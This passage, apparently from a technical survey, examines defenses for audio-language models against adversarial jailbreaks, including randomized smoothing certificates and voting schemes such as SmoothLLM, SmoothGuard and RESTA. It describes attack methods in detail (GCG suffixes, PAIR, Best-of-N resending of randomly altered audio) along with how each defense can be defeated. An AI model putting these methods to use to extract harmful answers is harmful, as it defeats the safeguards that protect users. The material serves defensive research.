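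Fan and colleagues therefore added a second stage to repair the damage. They purified clean recordings and trained another diffusion model to turn the results back into the originals. The training needed no protected recordings, because clean and protected speech are similar after purification. To preserve the words, they also gave the second model a rough spectrogram assembled from a transcript using the average sound of each phoneme.

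Together, the two stages raised acceptance to 71% with one verifier and 82% with the other. Without the transcript, the figures were 70% and 79%, so most of the improvement came from the repair. The second stage couldn't replace the first, because on its own it reached only 35% and 37%.

An audio-language model could use the same design to recover a user's voice after purification, but the transcript would be a weak point. Fan and colleagues could rely on it because the protective perturbations target the voice and leave the words intact. A perturbation aimed at an audio-language model might also make the speech recognizer transcribe the wrong words, which the second stage would then build into the speech.

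None of these studies measures the loss of emotion or background sound, so a defender can only infer it from how each method works. Emotion depends partly on pitch, timing and loudness, which a mel spectrogram mostly preserves, and partly on breathiness and roughness, which a vocoder has to reconstruct. A codec with few codes may weaken the same details. A diffusion purifier that adds little noise should keep a sentence's overall intonation, but it can lose quiet sighs and trembling.

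The training data probably matters most for background sound. A vocoder or diffusion model that has learned only from speech may turn a dog's bark into a speech-like noise or remove it. A codec trained on music and everyday sounds should reproduce the bark better, but it will also be better at reproducing an attack that resembles those sounds.

### The missing tests on audio jailbreaks

A literature search found no test of diffusion purification or vocoder resynthesis against jailbreaks of an audio-language model. Neither method was among the defenses that Chen and colleagues or Feng and colleagues tried. The EnCodec experiment on Qwen2-Audio comes closest, but its attacks weren't jailbreaks.

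Results on spoken digits are a poor guide to how much a purifier would damage longer speech. A network can recognize digits even when much of the sound is lost, because it only has to tell ten words apart. A spoken request can contain dozens of words, and changing one can reverse its meaning.

AudioPure also works less well against louder perturbations. With AudioPure set to step 5, Wu and colleagues' network classified 82% of attacked digits correctly when the attacker could change each sample by up to 0.01, but only 42% at 0.03 and none at 0.05. When Peri and colleagues' attacker prepared for added noise, the perturbations averaged 10 dB below the speech, or about 0.03 for speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1. The comparison is rough because the tasks and attacks differ, but a user who uploads their own recording could make the perturbation at least that loud.

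## What randomized smoothing can guarantee for audio

All the results so far come from testing defenses against particular attacks, so a better attack could still succeed. Randomized smoothing can rule this out for small perturbations. The defender runs the model on many noisy copies of a recording and takes the most common result. If that result is common enough, a theorem gives a perturbation size below which no attack can change it.

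### The theorem

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the theorem for classifiers and tested it on images. An audio-language model produces text rather than choosing a class, but a judge can label each answer "harmful" or "not harmful", which reduces the outcome to two classes.

Let x be a recording, and let the defender add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample. Suppose that the judge calls the model's answer "not harmful" with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed verdict is the one that the judge gives more than half the time. It remains "not harmful" for x + δ as long as the perturbation δ satisfies

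$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \;<\; R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The left side is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of its energy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. R is the certified radius.

The perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the shifted cloud mostly overlaps the original one, so the model receives nearly the same mix of recordings and gives nearly the same mix of answers. The proof considers the worst possible model with a given p, for which all recordings that get harmful answers lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the perturbation. If 99% of the cloud is on the safe side, the boundary is 2.33σ from the center, and any shorter shift leaves more than half of the cloud on the safe side.

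The theorem assumes nothing else about the model, which can be any size and can sample its output randomly. The defender doesn't need the model's weights. A real model may resist perturbations larger than R, but nobody can prove that from p alone.

### A five-second request

Take a five-second request of 80,000 samples with a typical amplitude of 0.1. Its Euclidean length is √(80,000 × 0.1²), or 28.3. The defender adds noise with σ = 0.01, which is 20 dB SNR, and establishes that p is at least 0.99. The certified radius is 0.01 × 2.33, or about 0.023. A perturbation of that length has an SPR of about 62 dB, so the guarantee covers every perturbation quieter than that. For a recording of N samples,

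$$\text{certified SPR} = \text{SNR} + 10\log_{10} N - 20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Making the noise one decibel louder extends the guarantee by one decibel if p stays the same. Doubling the length of the recording weakens it by three decibels. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise than small ones, which compensates for their larger number of pixels. Longer requests don't tolerate more noise, because the model still has to recognize each word from the samples that contain it.

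This guarantee would just about cover the perturbations that Peri and colleagues optimized against undefended models, which averaged 62 to 68 dB. But an attacker has little reason to keep perturbations that quiet. In Peri and colleagues' adaptive test, they averaged 10 dB, which for this request is about 380 times the certified radius. To cover them with p at 0.99, the defender would need noise 38 times the amplitude of the speech.

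The guarantee also gets weaker toward the edge of the radius, because it ensures only that most noisy copies produce safe answers. At half the radius, or 68 dB, as many as 12% of the copies could produce harmful answers, and just inside the full radius, at 62 dB, almost half could. A system that answers from a single noisy copy would take that risk on every request.

### How many copies a proof takes

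The defender can't calculate p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Suppose the judge calls all n answers "not harmful". If p were below 0.99, the chance of this would be less than 0.99ⁿ. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the defender needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.001, which takes 688 copies. If the judge calls one answer harmful, the defender needs 920 copies.

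The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of copies, again assuming that every answer is safe.

| Copies | Proven p | Certified radius | Certified SPR for the five-second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 120 dB |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 66 dB |
| 688 | 0.990 | 2.33σ | 62 dB |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 59 dB |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 57 dB |

Ten unanimous answers prove almost nothing, and going from 688 copies to 100,000 gains only about 4 dB.

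The defender can do this work in advance on a set of test requests. A certificate for a clean recording covers every perturbed version within the radius, so the live system only needs enough copies to identify the majority verdict. If the vote is too close, it abstains. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker can force abstentions with a perturbation inside the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even. A speech system could refuse whenever it abstains, but an attacker could then make it refuse other people's harmless requests.

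### Changes that the guarantee doesn't cover

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how different two recordings sound. Turning up the volume of the five-second request by 0.1% moves it by 0.028, which is outside the certified radius. Delaying a 200 Hz hum of the same amplitude and duration by one sample moves it about 95 times the radius. Changes of speed, accent or wording also fall far outside the radius because they alter most of the samples. The model may handle all of these changes correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

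A sound added after the speech makes the recording longer, so the theorem applies only if the system pads every recording with silence to a fixed length. The added sound then counts as a perturbation of that silence. To stay within the radius, a one-second sound would need an amplitude below 0.0002, or about six of the smallest steps in a 16-bit recording.

Smoothing also can't make a model safer than it is under noise. If the model complies with a plainly spoken harmful request, it will probably comply with most of the noisy copies too, so there is no safe verdict to certify. A model that misunderstood every noisy copy could have a large certified radius, so the defender also has to report how useful the model is at the same noise level.

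### Where the defender adds the noise

The guarantee covers changes only to the form of the audio that receives the noise, such as the waveform or the spectrogram. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, using small networks that classify spoken keywords and environmental sounds. They counted a recording as certified if the smoothed classifier was right and the radius was above zero. Adding noise to the spectrogram certified 68.4% of environmental sounds, and adding it to the waveform certified 65.5%. However, the spectrogram radius cannot be converted directly into a radius for the waveform that an attacker sends.

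If software clips the noisy waveform at full volume, the theorem still applies, but to the clipping and the classifier together. Clipping lowered the share of certified keywords from 92.3% to 80.1%.

Park and colleagues also show why a radius needs converting to decibels. At their quietest noise setting, the median radius was the same for one-second keywords and five-second environmental sounds, but it corresponded to 84 dB for the keywords and 91 dB for the environmental sounds. The median was also the largest radius they could prove with 10,000 copies, so it reflects the sample size more than the classifiers' robustness.

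The theorem also requires the same σ for every input, whereas Peri and colleagues set the noise relative to each recording's energy. A perturbation at 62 dB would change that noise level by less than 0.1%. The practical difference is therefore small, but the proof as stated doesn't cover noise that varies with the input.

### Certified accuracy on spoken digits

Wu and colleagues calculated certificates for AudioPure on their spoken-digit network, using 100,000 noisy copies. They added much more noise than in their other experiments and removed it with a single denoising step. The table gives the percentage of digits each system classified correctly with at least the stated radius, for σ = 0.5. The second column assumes one-second recordings with a typical amplitude of 0.1.

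| Certified radius | Equivalent SPR | Ordinary network | Network trained on noisy digits | AudioPure with the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 49 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 34 dB | 21 | 39 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 28 dB | 12 | 33 | 35 |
| 1.0 | 22 dB | 4 | 14 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 19 dB | 3 | 3 | 13 |

AudioPure helped most at large radii, which cover far louder perturbations than the 62 dB in the worked example. However, the smoothed versions classified fewer than half the digits correctly even at radius zero, while the network without noise classified all of them correctly. At the assumed amplitude, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is five times as large as the speech. One of the paper's formulas treats 0.5 as the variance, which would make the noise louder still. A few digits may still be recognizable in such noise, but a sentence of ordinary speech probably would not be.

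The certified figures are also much lower than the accuracy under actual attack. AudioPure classified 84% of digits correctly in the earlier test with an energy limit, which allowed perturbations of length up to 0.253. The certified figure at a radius of 0.25 is 40%. The gap is partly because a certificate has to hold against every possible attack, and partly because the certified system used much louder noise.

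### Voting on transcripts

Noisy copies of a spoken digit often get the same label because there are only ten options, but transcripts of whole sentences almost never match. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so a vote on complete sentences had no clear winner.

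They voted on individual words instead, using ROVER, a 1997 NIST program for combining the outputs of several speech recognizers. It aligns the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. If three copies give "turn of the light", "turn off a light" and "burn off the light", the vote produces "turn off the light", although none of the transcripts was correct.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised the DeepSpeech2 recognizer's word error rate on read English from 9.7% to 27%. Voting on 100 complete transcripts left the rate at 27%, while ROVER with 16 copies lowered it to 20%. After further training on noisy speech, the recognizer had a word error rate of 9% with ROVER.

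Olivier and Raj then attacked 100 recordings, averaging gradients over 16 noisy runs to account for the defense. Perturbations at 25 dB SPR raised the error rate to 100% without a defense and to 59% with the noise-trained recognizer and ROVER voting. With noise but no voting, the same recognizer had an error rate of 57%, so the protection came from the noise and the training. Voting mainly reduced errors on ordinary speech.

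They also described how to certify a transcript. The defender chooses a sentence and asks whether the transcript of a noisy copy of the audio stays within a set word error rate of that sentence. This is a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing theorem applies. They didn't calculate any radii, because tens of thousands of runs per sentence would have taken too long on their one graphics card.

### Certificates for language models

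Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certified a judge's verdicts this way for images. They gave LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, typed harmful requests and an image, added noise to the image, and had the language model Gemma 2 label each answer harmful or harmless. One of the four requests they plot failed to certify because most of the answers were harmful. On average, 100 noisy copies gave about half the certified radius of 10,000. With the copies running in parallel on four A100 graphics processors, up to 50 took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

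The judge's mistakes need a correction. If the judge is wrong a fraction ε of the time, equally often in both directions, and q is the proven share of "harmless" verdicts, then the true share of harmless answers is at least

$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

For any q above one half and ε below one half, this is never lower than q, so the defender can safely use q. That no longer holds if the judge misses harmful answers more often than it flags safe ones. For example, if it misses half of the harmful answers and never flags a safe one, a measured safe rate of 99% means a true rate of 98%, which weakens the guarantee by about 1 dB. Repeated mistakes are more serious. Noisy copies of the same request may produce similar answers, so a judge that misreads one could misread them all, and the defender would certify a harmful answer as safe.

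The image results probably don't carry over to speech at similar noise levels. Seferis and colleagues left the typed request untouched, so even heavy noise on the image couldn't obscure it. In a spoken request, the noise that disrupts a perturbation also obscures the words. Text certificates don't apply to changes in sound either. The one in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), for example, holds only when an attacker changes a limited number of tokens.

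A literature search found no certified radius for an audio-language model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certification as best suited to individual components, such as encoders, and as still challenging for a whole model that combines several kinds of input and generates text. A certificate for the encoder alone wouldn't establish that the language model refuses. But a defender with an open model could apply the judge-based method directly. The guarantee in the worked example would require at least 68,800 answers and as many judge verdicts for 100 test requests.

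## Voting over answers to many noisy copies

Proving stability takes hundreds of noisy copies per recording, but a vote over ten might still stop many attacks in practice. It is hard to decide what to count, because whole answers, like the transcripts in Olivier and Raj's tests, rarely match word for word.

A defender can get around this in several ways. A judge can label each answer harmful or harmless, and the defender counts the labels. A program can group similar answers and reply with one from the largest group. The model can also write a single answer for all the copies, choosing each token by vote. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on text and images.

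### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, introduced voting as a defense against jailbreaks of text models. One of the attacks they studied, GCG, appends an optimized string of nonsense characters to a harmful request. They found that changing a small share of those characters at random usually broke the attack. Their defense has five steps:

1. Copy the request N times and randomly change a set percentage of the characters in each copy. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defender doesn't know which part is the attack.
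2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer harmful or harmless.
4. Set the verdict to "harmful" if more than half of the answers are harmful, and to "harmless" otherwise.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the verdict.

With ten copies, a harmful verdict needs six harmful answers, and a tie counts as harmless.

The last step has two weaknesses. First, if most answers are harmful, the program returns a harmful one, although a defender who trusts the judge could refuse instead. Second, "harmless" covers useful answers, mistaken refusals and nonsense. Someone with an ordinary question gets a random pick from these, so the vote doesn't improve the quality of the answer.

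GCG succeeded 98% of the time on the undefended Vicuna model and 51% on Llama 2. When the defense used more than six copies with randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes a persuasive request, the defense only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also made the models less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

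Too many changes can also cause the judge to mislabel replies. When Robey and colleagues changed many characters, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Several common judges label that reply as a jailbreak.

### What a majority does to the odds

Suppose that each noisy copy has the same chance p of getting a harmful answer, independent of the others. The chance that at least six of ten answers are harmful is

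$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

| Chance of harm per copy | Harmful majority of 10 copies | Harmful majority of 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 37.7% | 44.4% |
| 70% | 85.0% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

With ten copies, voting lowers the risk only if the noise has already brought the chance of harm per copy below about 58%, and this limit moves toward 50% as copies are added. A 30% chance per copy becomes about 5% after the vote, but a 70% chance becomes about 85%.

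The calculation also assumes that every attacked recording has the same chance of success, but a published attack success rate is an average. Suppose 30 of 100 attacked recordings succeed when the defender adds noise once. If each recording had a 30% chance, a vote over ten copies would leave about five successes. But if 30 recordings succeed regardless of the noise and the other 70 never do, the vote leaves all 30. A defender can tell these cases apart by running each attacked recording with 50 different draws of noise and counting its harmful answers.

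Voting is better suited to occasional failures that the noise itself causes. For SpeechGPT, these occurred in perhaps 8% of tries. If these failures are independent, six or more of ten copies would fail in fewer than one in 10,000 requests.

### SmoothGuard

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers with one another instead of using a judge. The method is for models that take images or sound along with text. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of nine copies of the image or recording, keeps the original as a tenth input, and leaves any typed text unchanged. The model answers all ten, and RoBERTa, a general-purpose text encoder, turns each answer into a vector. K-means clustering then divides the vectors into two groups, so that each vector is closer to its own group's average than to the other's. The program returns the answer whose vector is nearest the larger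 group's average.

Su and colleagues expect ordinary answers to cluster closely and form the majority, and attack-influenced answers to be in the minority. They include the original input so that ordinary requests get answers close to the model's usual quality. They also mention a vote based on sentiment analysis but give no rule for it.

The SmoothGuard experiments used two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters. The attack on each model was a single adversarial image, optimized to work with many typed harmful requests. The safety classifier LlamaGuard judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rates.

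| Type of request | LLaVA-1.5, no defense | LLaVA-1.5, SmoothGuard | Qwen2.5-VL, no defense | Qwen2.5-VL, SmoothGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 58.8% | 28.9% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 29.5% | 14.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Malware | 34.1% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Physical harm | 52.1% | 29.9% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Economic harm | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fraud | 51.3% | 16.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
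| Sexual content | 54.1% | 45.9% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Average | 41.4% | 23.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

On LLaVA-1.5, the defense prevented fewer than half of the successful attacks overall. It worked well for fraud but hardly reduced successes for sexual content. The attack seldom worked on Qwen2.5-VL even without the defense. The percentages for that model are consistent with a drop from 22 harmful answers to 10 among about 830 requests.

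The experiments don't compare the vote with a single noisy copy, so the noise alone may account for much of the improvement. On a subset of requests to which the undefended model gave harmful answers 58.8% of the time, SmoothGuard reduced the rate to 30.9% at a noise level of 0.1 and 25.8% at 0.3, but noise above 0.3 brought no consistent further gain. The attacks that still succeeded probably worked on most of the noisy copies. That would be unsurprising for an image optimized to work with many requests, since universal perturbations of audio also tend to survive noise.

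At a noise level of 0.1, the models answered ordinary questions about images almost as well as before. But the questions were typed, as in Seferis and colleagues' image tests, so the noise didn't affect them. Su and colleagues left text unchanged because altering it had severely reduced performance.

They define an audio version that adds noise to the waveform or the spectrogram, but they test only images and leave audio to future work. The noise level used for images wouldn't carry over to audio, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be as loud as speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1.

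### When the larger cluster is harmful

SmoothGuard's clustering step does not check whether the larger group of answers is safe. If six of the ten answers comply with a harmful request, SmoothGuard will probably return one of them.

Including the original also helps the attacker. An attack that works on the undefended model gets a harmful answer from the unaltered copy, so it needs only five more from the nine noisy copies to reach six harmful answers. If each noisy copy has a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer, the attack succeeds 9.9% of the time, compared with 4.7% for ten noisy copies. Both figures assume that the clusters separate harmful answers from harmless ones perfectly.

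The clusters may not divide the answers that way, because k-means produces two clusters even when all ten answers agree. Splitting ten refusals into short and long ones is harmless, since either cluster supplies a refusal. The risk is greater when there are three kinds of answer. Suppose four copies get short refusals, three get long harmful answers, and three get long irrelevant answers because the noise hid some words. K-means may put the six long answers in one cluster, which would outvote the refusals even though refusing was the most common response. The answer nearest the center of that cluster could be harmful.

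Such a split is more likely with speech than with images, because noise can cause the model to misrecognize the request. A defender could have a judge check the chosen answer, but the main advantage of clustering was that it didn't need a judge.

### RESTA

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents RESTA, a defense for text models that holds votes while the model is still writing its answer. Text models turn each token of a request into a vector called an embedding. RESTA makes ten copies of these vectors, adds different noise to each copy, and has the model predict the next token from each one. The most common prediction becomes the first token of the answer. RESTA then appends that token to every copy and repeats the vote.

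After 20 tokens, the voting stops and the model finishes the answer from the original request, without noise. Hase and colleagues rely on the fact that a model tends to keep refusing once it has started. This avoids using a judge or generating ten complete answers.

The table shows their results on Vicuna-13B. The last column shows usefulness, measured as the percentage of ordinary instructions for which an evaluating model preferred the answer to a reference answer, adjusted for answer length.

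| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% |
| RESTA, noise level 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% |

RESTA stopped more attacks than SmoothLLM and preserved much more of the model's usefulness. The token vote alone doesn't explain this, because when Hase and colleagues kept the vote but changed characters instead of embeddings, 44% of the GCG attacks succeeded in the version they chose for comparison.

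A minority of copies can also win because the most common token doesn't need a majority. Suppose four of ten copies predict "Sure", three "I", two "Sorry" and one "Unfortunately". "Sure" wins although the other six copies were probably starting a refusal, and every copy then continues from "Sure".

A defender could apply the same vote to an audio-language model by adding noise to copies of the recording, but once the voting stopped, the model would continue from the original recording, which still contains the perturbation. Voting on the opening may be enough against attacks that only push the model to begin by agreeing, but an attack that allowed a harmless opening and steered the later text could get around the vote. Hase and colleagues give no formal guarantee for RESTA.

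### Rewording the copies

Random changes to text make a request harder to understand, which limits how many changes a defender can make. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, reword each copy instead. The language model itself performs one of seven operations, such as correcting the spelling, translating or summarizing, and a small trained network chooses which one suits the request. This method can weaken jailbreaks that rely on wording, which remain intact when noise is added. For example, a summary can drop the fictional story around a harmful request.

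The judge in this method labels answers as refusals or non-refusals rather than harmful or harmless, which works better for ordinary requests. If three of ten noisy copies of a request are mistakenly refused, the other seven outvote them and the user does not see a refusal.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The defense randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the request, then repairs the copy with one of the rewording operations. If most copies get an answer rather than a refusal, it returns the model's answer to the original request. The table shows the results on Vicuna-7B, with accuracy at following ordinary instructions in the last column. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

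| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Rewording accounts for most of the improvement over SmoothLLM, and adding random changes before rewording helps only a little more. The reported PAIR percentages are all even, which suggests 50 requests per test. If so, the two rewording methods differ by one request on that attack.

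The closest equivalent for audio would be to add noise to each copy, denoise it, and then vote over the answers, as Wu and colleagues did for certified digit recognition. Rewording a spoken request would require a transcript, which omits the tone of voice.

### What the guarantees assume

Lin and colleagues prove that a vote over N copies succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if the chance of a refusal on each copy, α, satisfies

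$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

For ten copies and 95% success, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact calculation above shows that 0.70 is enough. For fewer than six copies, the bound requires α to be greater than 1, so it gives no 95% guarantee for the two-copy version that the researchers tested as a way to reduce computation.

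The proof also doesn't establish that α is high enough for any particular attack. To connect α to the amount of disruption, Lin and colleagues assume that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to the share of the text that changes. They call this a Lipschitz condition, but a Lipschitz condition limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't guarantee that it rises.

SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumes that, for some number k, an attack always fails once k or more characters of the attacker's string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attack success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker, probabilistic one, in which the chance of a harmful answer is at most ε once k characters have changed.

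In their worked example, GCG attacks Llama 2 with a 100-character string in a 240-character prompt, and the defender changes 10% of the characters. They take k = 6 and ε = 5% from measured success rates, and their formula gives each copy at least a 93% chance of a harmless answer. They suggest ten copies to reach 95% overall, but by the same formula two would be enough. The attack would succeed only if both copies gave harmful answers, which has a chance of less than 1%.

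That result looks too good because ε is an average over many attack strings, while the formula applies it to each string separately. If one string in twenty survived almost any change, those strings would win the vote however many copies the defender used, and the overall success rate would stay near 5%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also exclude attackers who adapt to the random changes, and caution that their fitted curves may not apply to other models and attacks. The certified radius for Gaussian noise needs no such assumptions about the attack.

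### Voting on speech

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) applies smoothing to a voice agent that listens and speaks at the same time. Its method, PALS-Certify, adds noise to the vectors inside the agent's neural codec, just before the codec rounds them to discrete codes. It does this 1,000 times, has a judge assign each response to a category, and takes a vote. The method certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5, measured on those vectors.

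The largest radius the researchers could certify corresponds to perturbations about 26 dB below the level at which the speech stops masking them. That is 5% of the amplitude of the attacks in their main tests, so the certificate doesn't cover those attacks. The paper's low attack success rates come from PALS-Train, a separate version trained with noise and run without voting, which reduced the jailbreak success rate from 76.2% to 9.1%.

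A comparison system based on Olivier and Raj's smoothing for speech recognition lowered jailbreak success to 24.4% but raised the word error rate from 7.4% to 9.8%. These results don't separate the effect of voting from that of noise.

Two other comparisons of defenses for audio-language models do not include voting. *AEGIS* (2026) compares its method with retraining, changes to the model's internal activations, and preprocessing with a speech recognizer. Feng and colleagues mention SmoothGuard only in their list of defenses that add noise.

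In *SpeechGuard*, attackers who hadn't prepared for the noise succeeded at most 8.1% of the time against one noisy copy at 60 dB, so voting could prevent at most another eight attacks in a hundred. The attacker who prepared for the noise succeeded 68.2% of the time against one copy. If every recording had that same chance, taking the majority answer from ten copies would raise the success rate to about 82%. Voting also wouldn't help with the edited speech in *GRM* that noise made more successful, because it doesn't change how the model responds to each copy. Voting has the most room to help against attacks between these extremes, which succeed on perhaps 20% to 40% of noisy copies.

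## When random changes to the audio help the attacker

Changes in speed, pitch, volume or background sound can break an optimized perturbation. But the same changes can make a model answer an ordinary harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, as noise sometimes did with SpeechGPT. An attacker can exploit this without gradients or any knowledge of the model, by sending randomly altered versions of one request until one gets a harmful answer. A defense that randomly alters the audio may produce some of these versions for the attacker.

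### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024) discovered this attack while looking for weaknesses in audio-language models, then extended it to text and images. For the audio tests, people read 159 harmful requests aloud. A program then altered each recording with a random combination of speed, pitch and volume changes and background speech, noise and music. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked by hand the ones it labeled harmful. They counted an incomplete answer as a success if it gave relevant information.

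With up to 7,200 tries per request, the attack succeeded for 59% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o Realtime, and 87% on DiVA, an open model. These models are from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

No single change explains the results. Each change alone raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points, and none of 480 random combinations worked on more than 4% of requests to either Gemini model. Classifiers trained to predict which altered recordings would succeed did only somewhat better than chance.

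Part of the attack's success comes from randomness in the models' answers. When Hughes and colleagues sent Gemini Flash recordings that had already worked once, it gave a harmful answer only 15% of the time on average, with a median of about 2%. But with 500 tries per request, altered recordings succeeded 3 times as often as repeats of the original on GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as often on Gemini Pro.

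The program that changed the speed introduced slight random variations, so running it twice with the same settings produced recordings that sounded identical but differed in over half of their samples. When the researchers regenerated successful recordings this way, the average success rate on Gemini Flash fell from 14.6% to 9.7%. Faint defensive noise might therefore make a jailbreak harder to repeat, even if the noise isn't optimized. This helps the defender little, because an attacker who wants the answer only once already has it.

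The paper reports its background-sound levels inconsistently. One appendix describes added noise as inaudible at −10 dB and dominant at 30 dB, the reverse of the usual signal-to-noise scale, while another appendix uses the usual direction. A defender therefore can't compare these levels directly with the 24 to 60 dB that Peri and colleagues tested.

### What repetition does to a 2.2% success rate

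With defensive noise at 30 dB and one try per recording, Peri and colleagues' attacks succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. An attacker who sends the same recording again gets a new draw of noise. As with voting, how much resending helps depends on how the successes are spread across requests.

If every request had an independent 2.2% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in N tries would be 1 − 0.978ᴺ, or 89% after 100 tries. If 2.2% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the success rate would stay at 2.2% regardless of the number of tries. The table compares these extremes with a mixed case in which 10% of requests have a 20% chance per try, 20% have a 1% chance, and 70% have a 0.01% chance.

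| Tries per request | Every request has a 2.2% chance | Mixed chances | 2.2% of requests always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 89.2% | 23.4% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 36.7% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 74.2% | 2.2% |

A test with one try per request can't tell these cases apart.

Measured curves look more like the mixed case. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate S after N tries roughly followed a power law:

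$$-\log S = a\,N^{-b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the type of input. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many tries halves the left side. An attack that succeeded for 10% of requests on the first try would then reach 32% after 10 tries, 56% after 100 and 75% after 1,000. Using the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the audio success rates at 7,200 tries with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

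Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this shape in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and found that the chance of failure on any one request falls exponentially with the number of tries, as it should if the tries are independent. But requests differ enormously in how likely a single try is to succeed. The easy ones succeed early, and after N tries most of those left have a chance of success per try below about 1/N, so the overall curve flattens.

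They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with a small chance p of success is proportional to p^(b−1). When b is 0.3, half of the requests with a chance below 0.1% also have a chance below 0.01%. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than a power law. Every request succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

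Later papers differ on how general the power law is. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for attacks that only slightly shift a model's output probabilities, and a much faster, exponential approach to full success for strong attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) presents a model in which success doesn't follow a clean power law. A defender should therefore be cautious about extending a fitted curve far beyond the number of tries they measured.

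### What a defender has to report

A test of a randomized defense should report the attack's success rate after different numbers of tries, for example 10 and 100, with new noise each time. It should also report how many harmful answers each request received. The test should cover both an attacker who resends one recording and an attacker who alters it between tries.

The defender also needs the same curves without the defense, because repeated attempts can help the attacker even without added noise. *Escaping Alignment* counts the altered versions of a prompt separately from the answers generated for each version. A defender can likewise count draws of noise separately from the answers generated for each draw, which would show how much of the risk comes from the noise and how much from the model's own randomness.

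A request that hasn't yet produced a harmful answer isn't necessarily safe. If each try has a 2.2% chance of producing one, there is still an 11% chance that 100 tries will produce none. Hughes and colleagues ran into this problem when they treated requests that hadn't yet succeeded as if they never would. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

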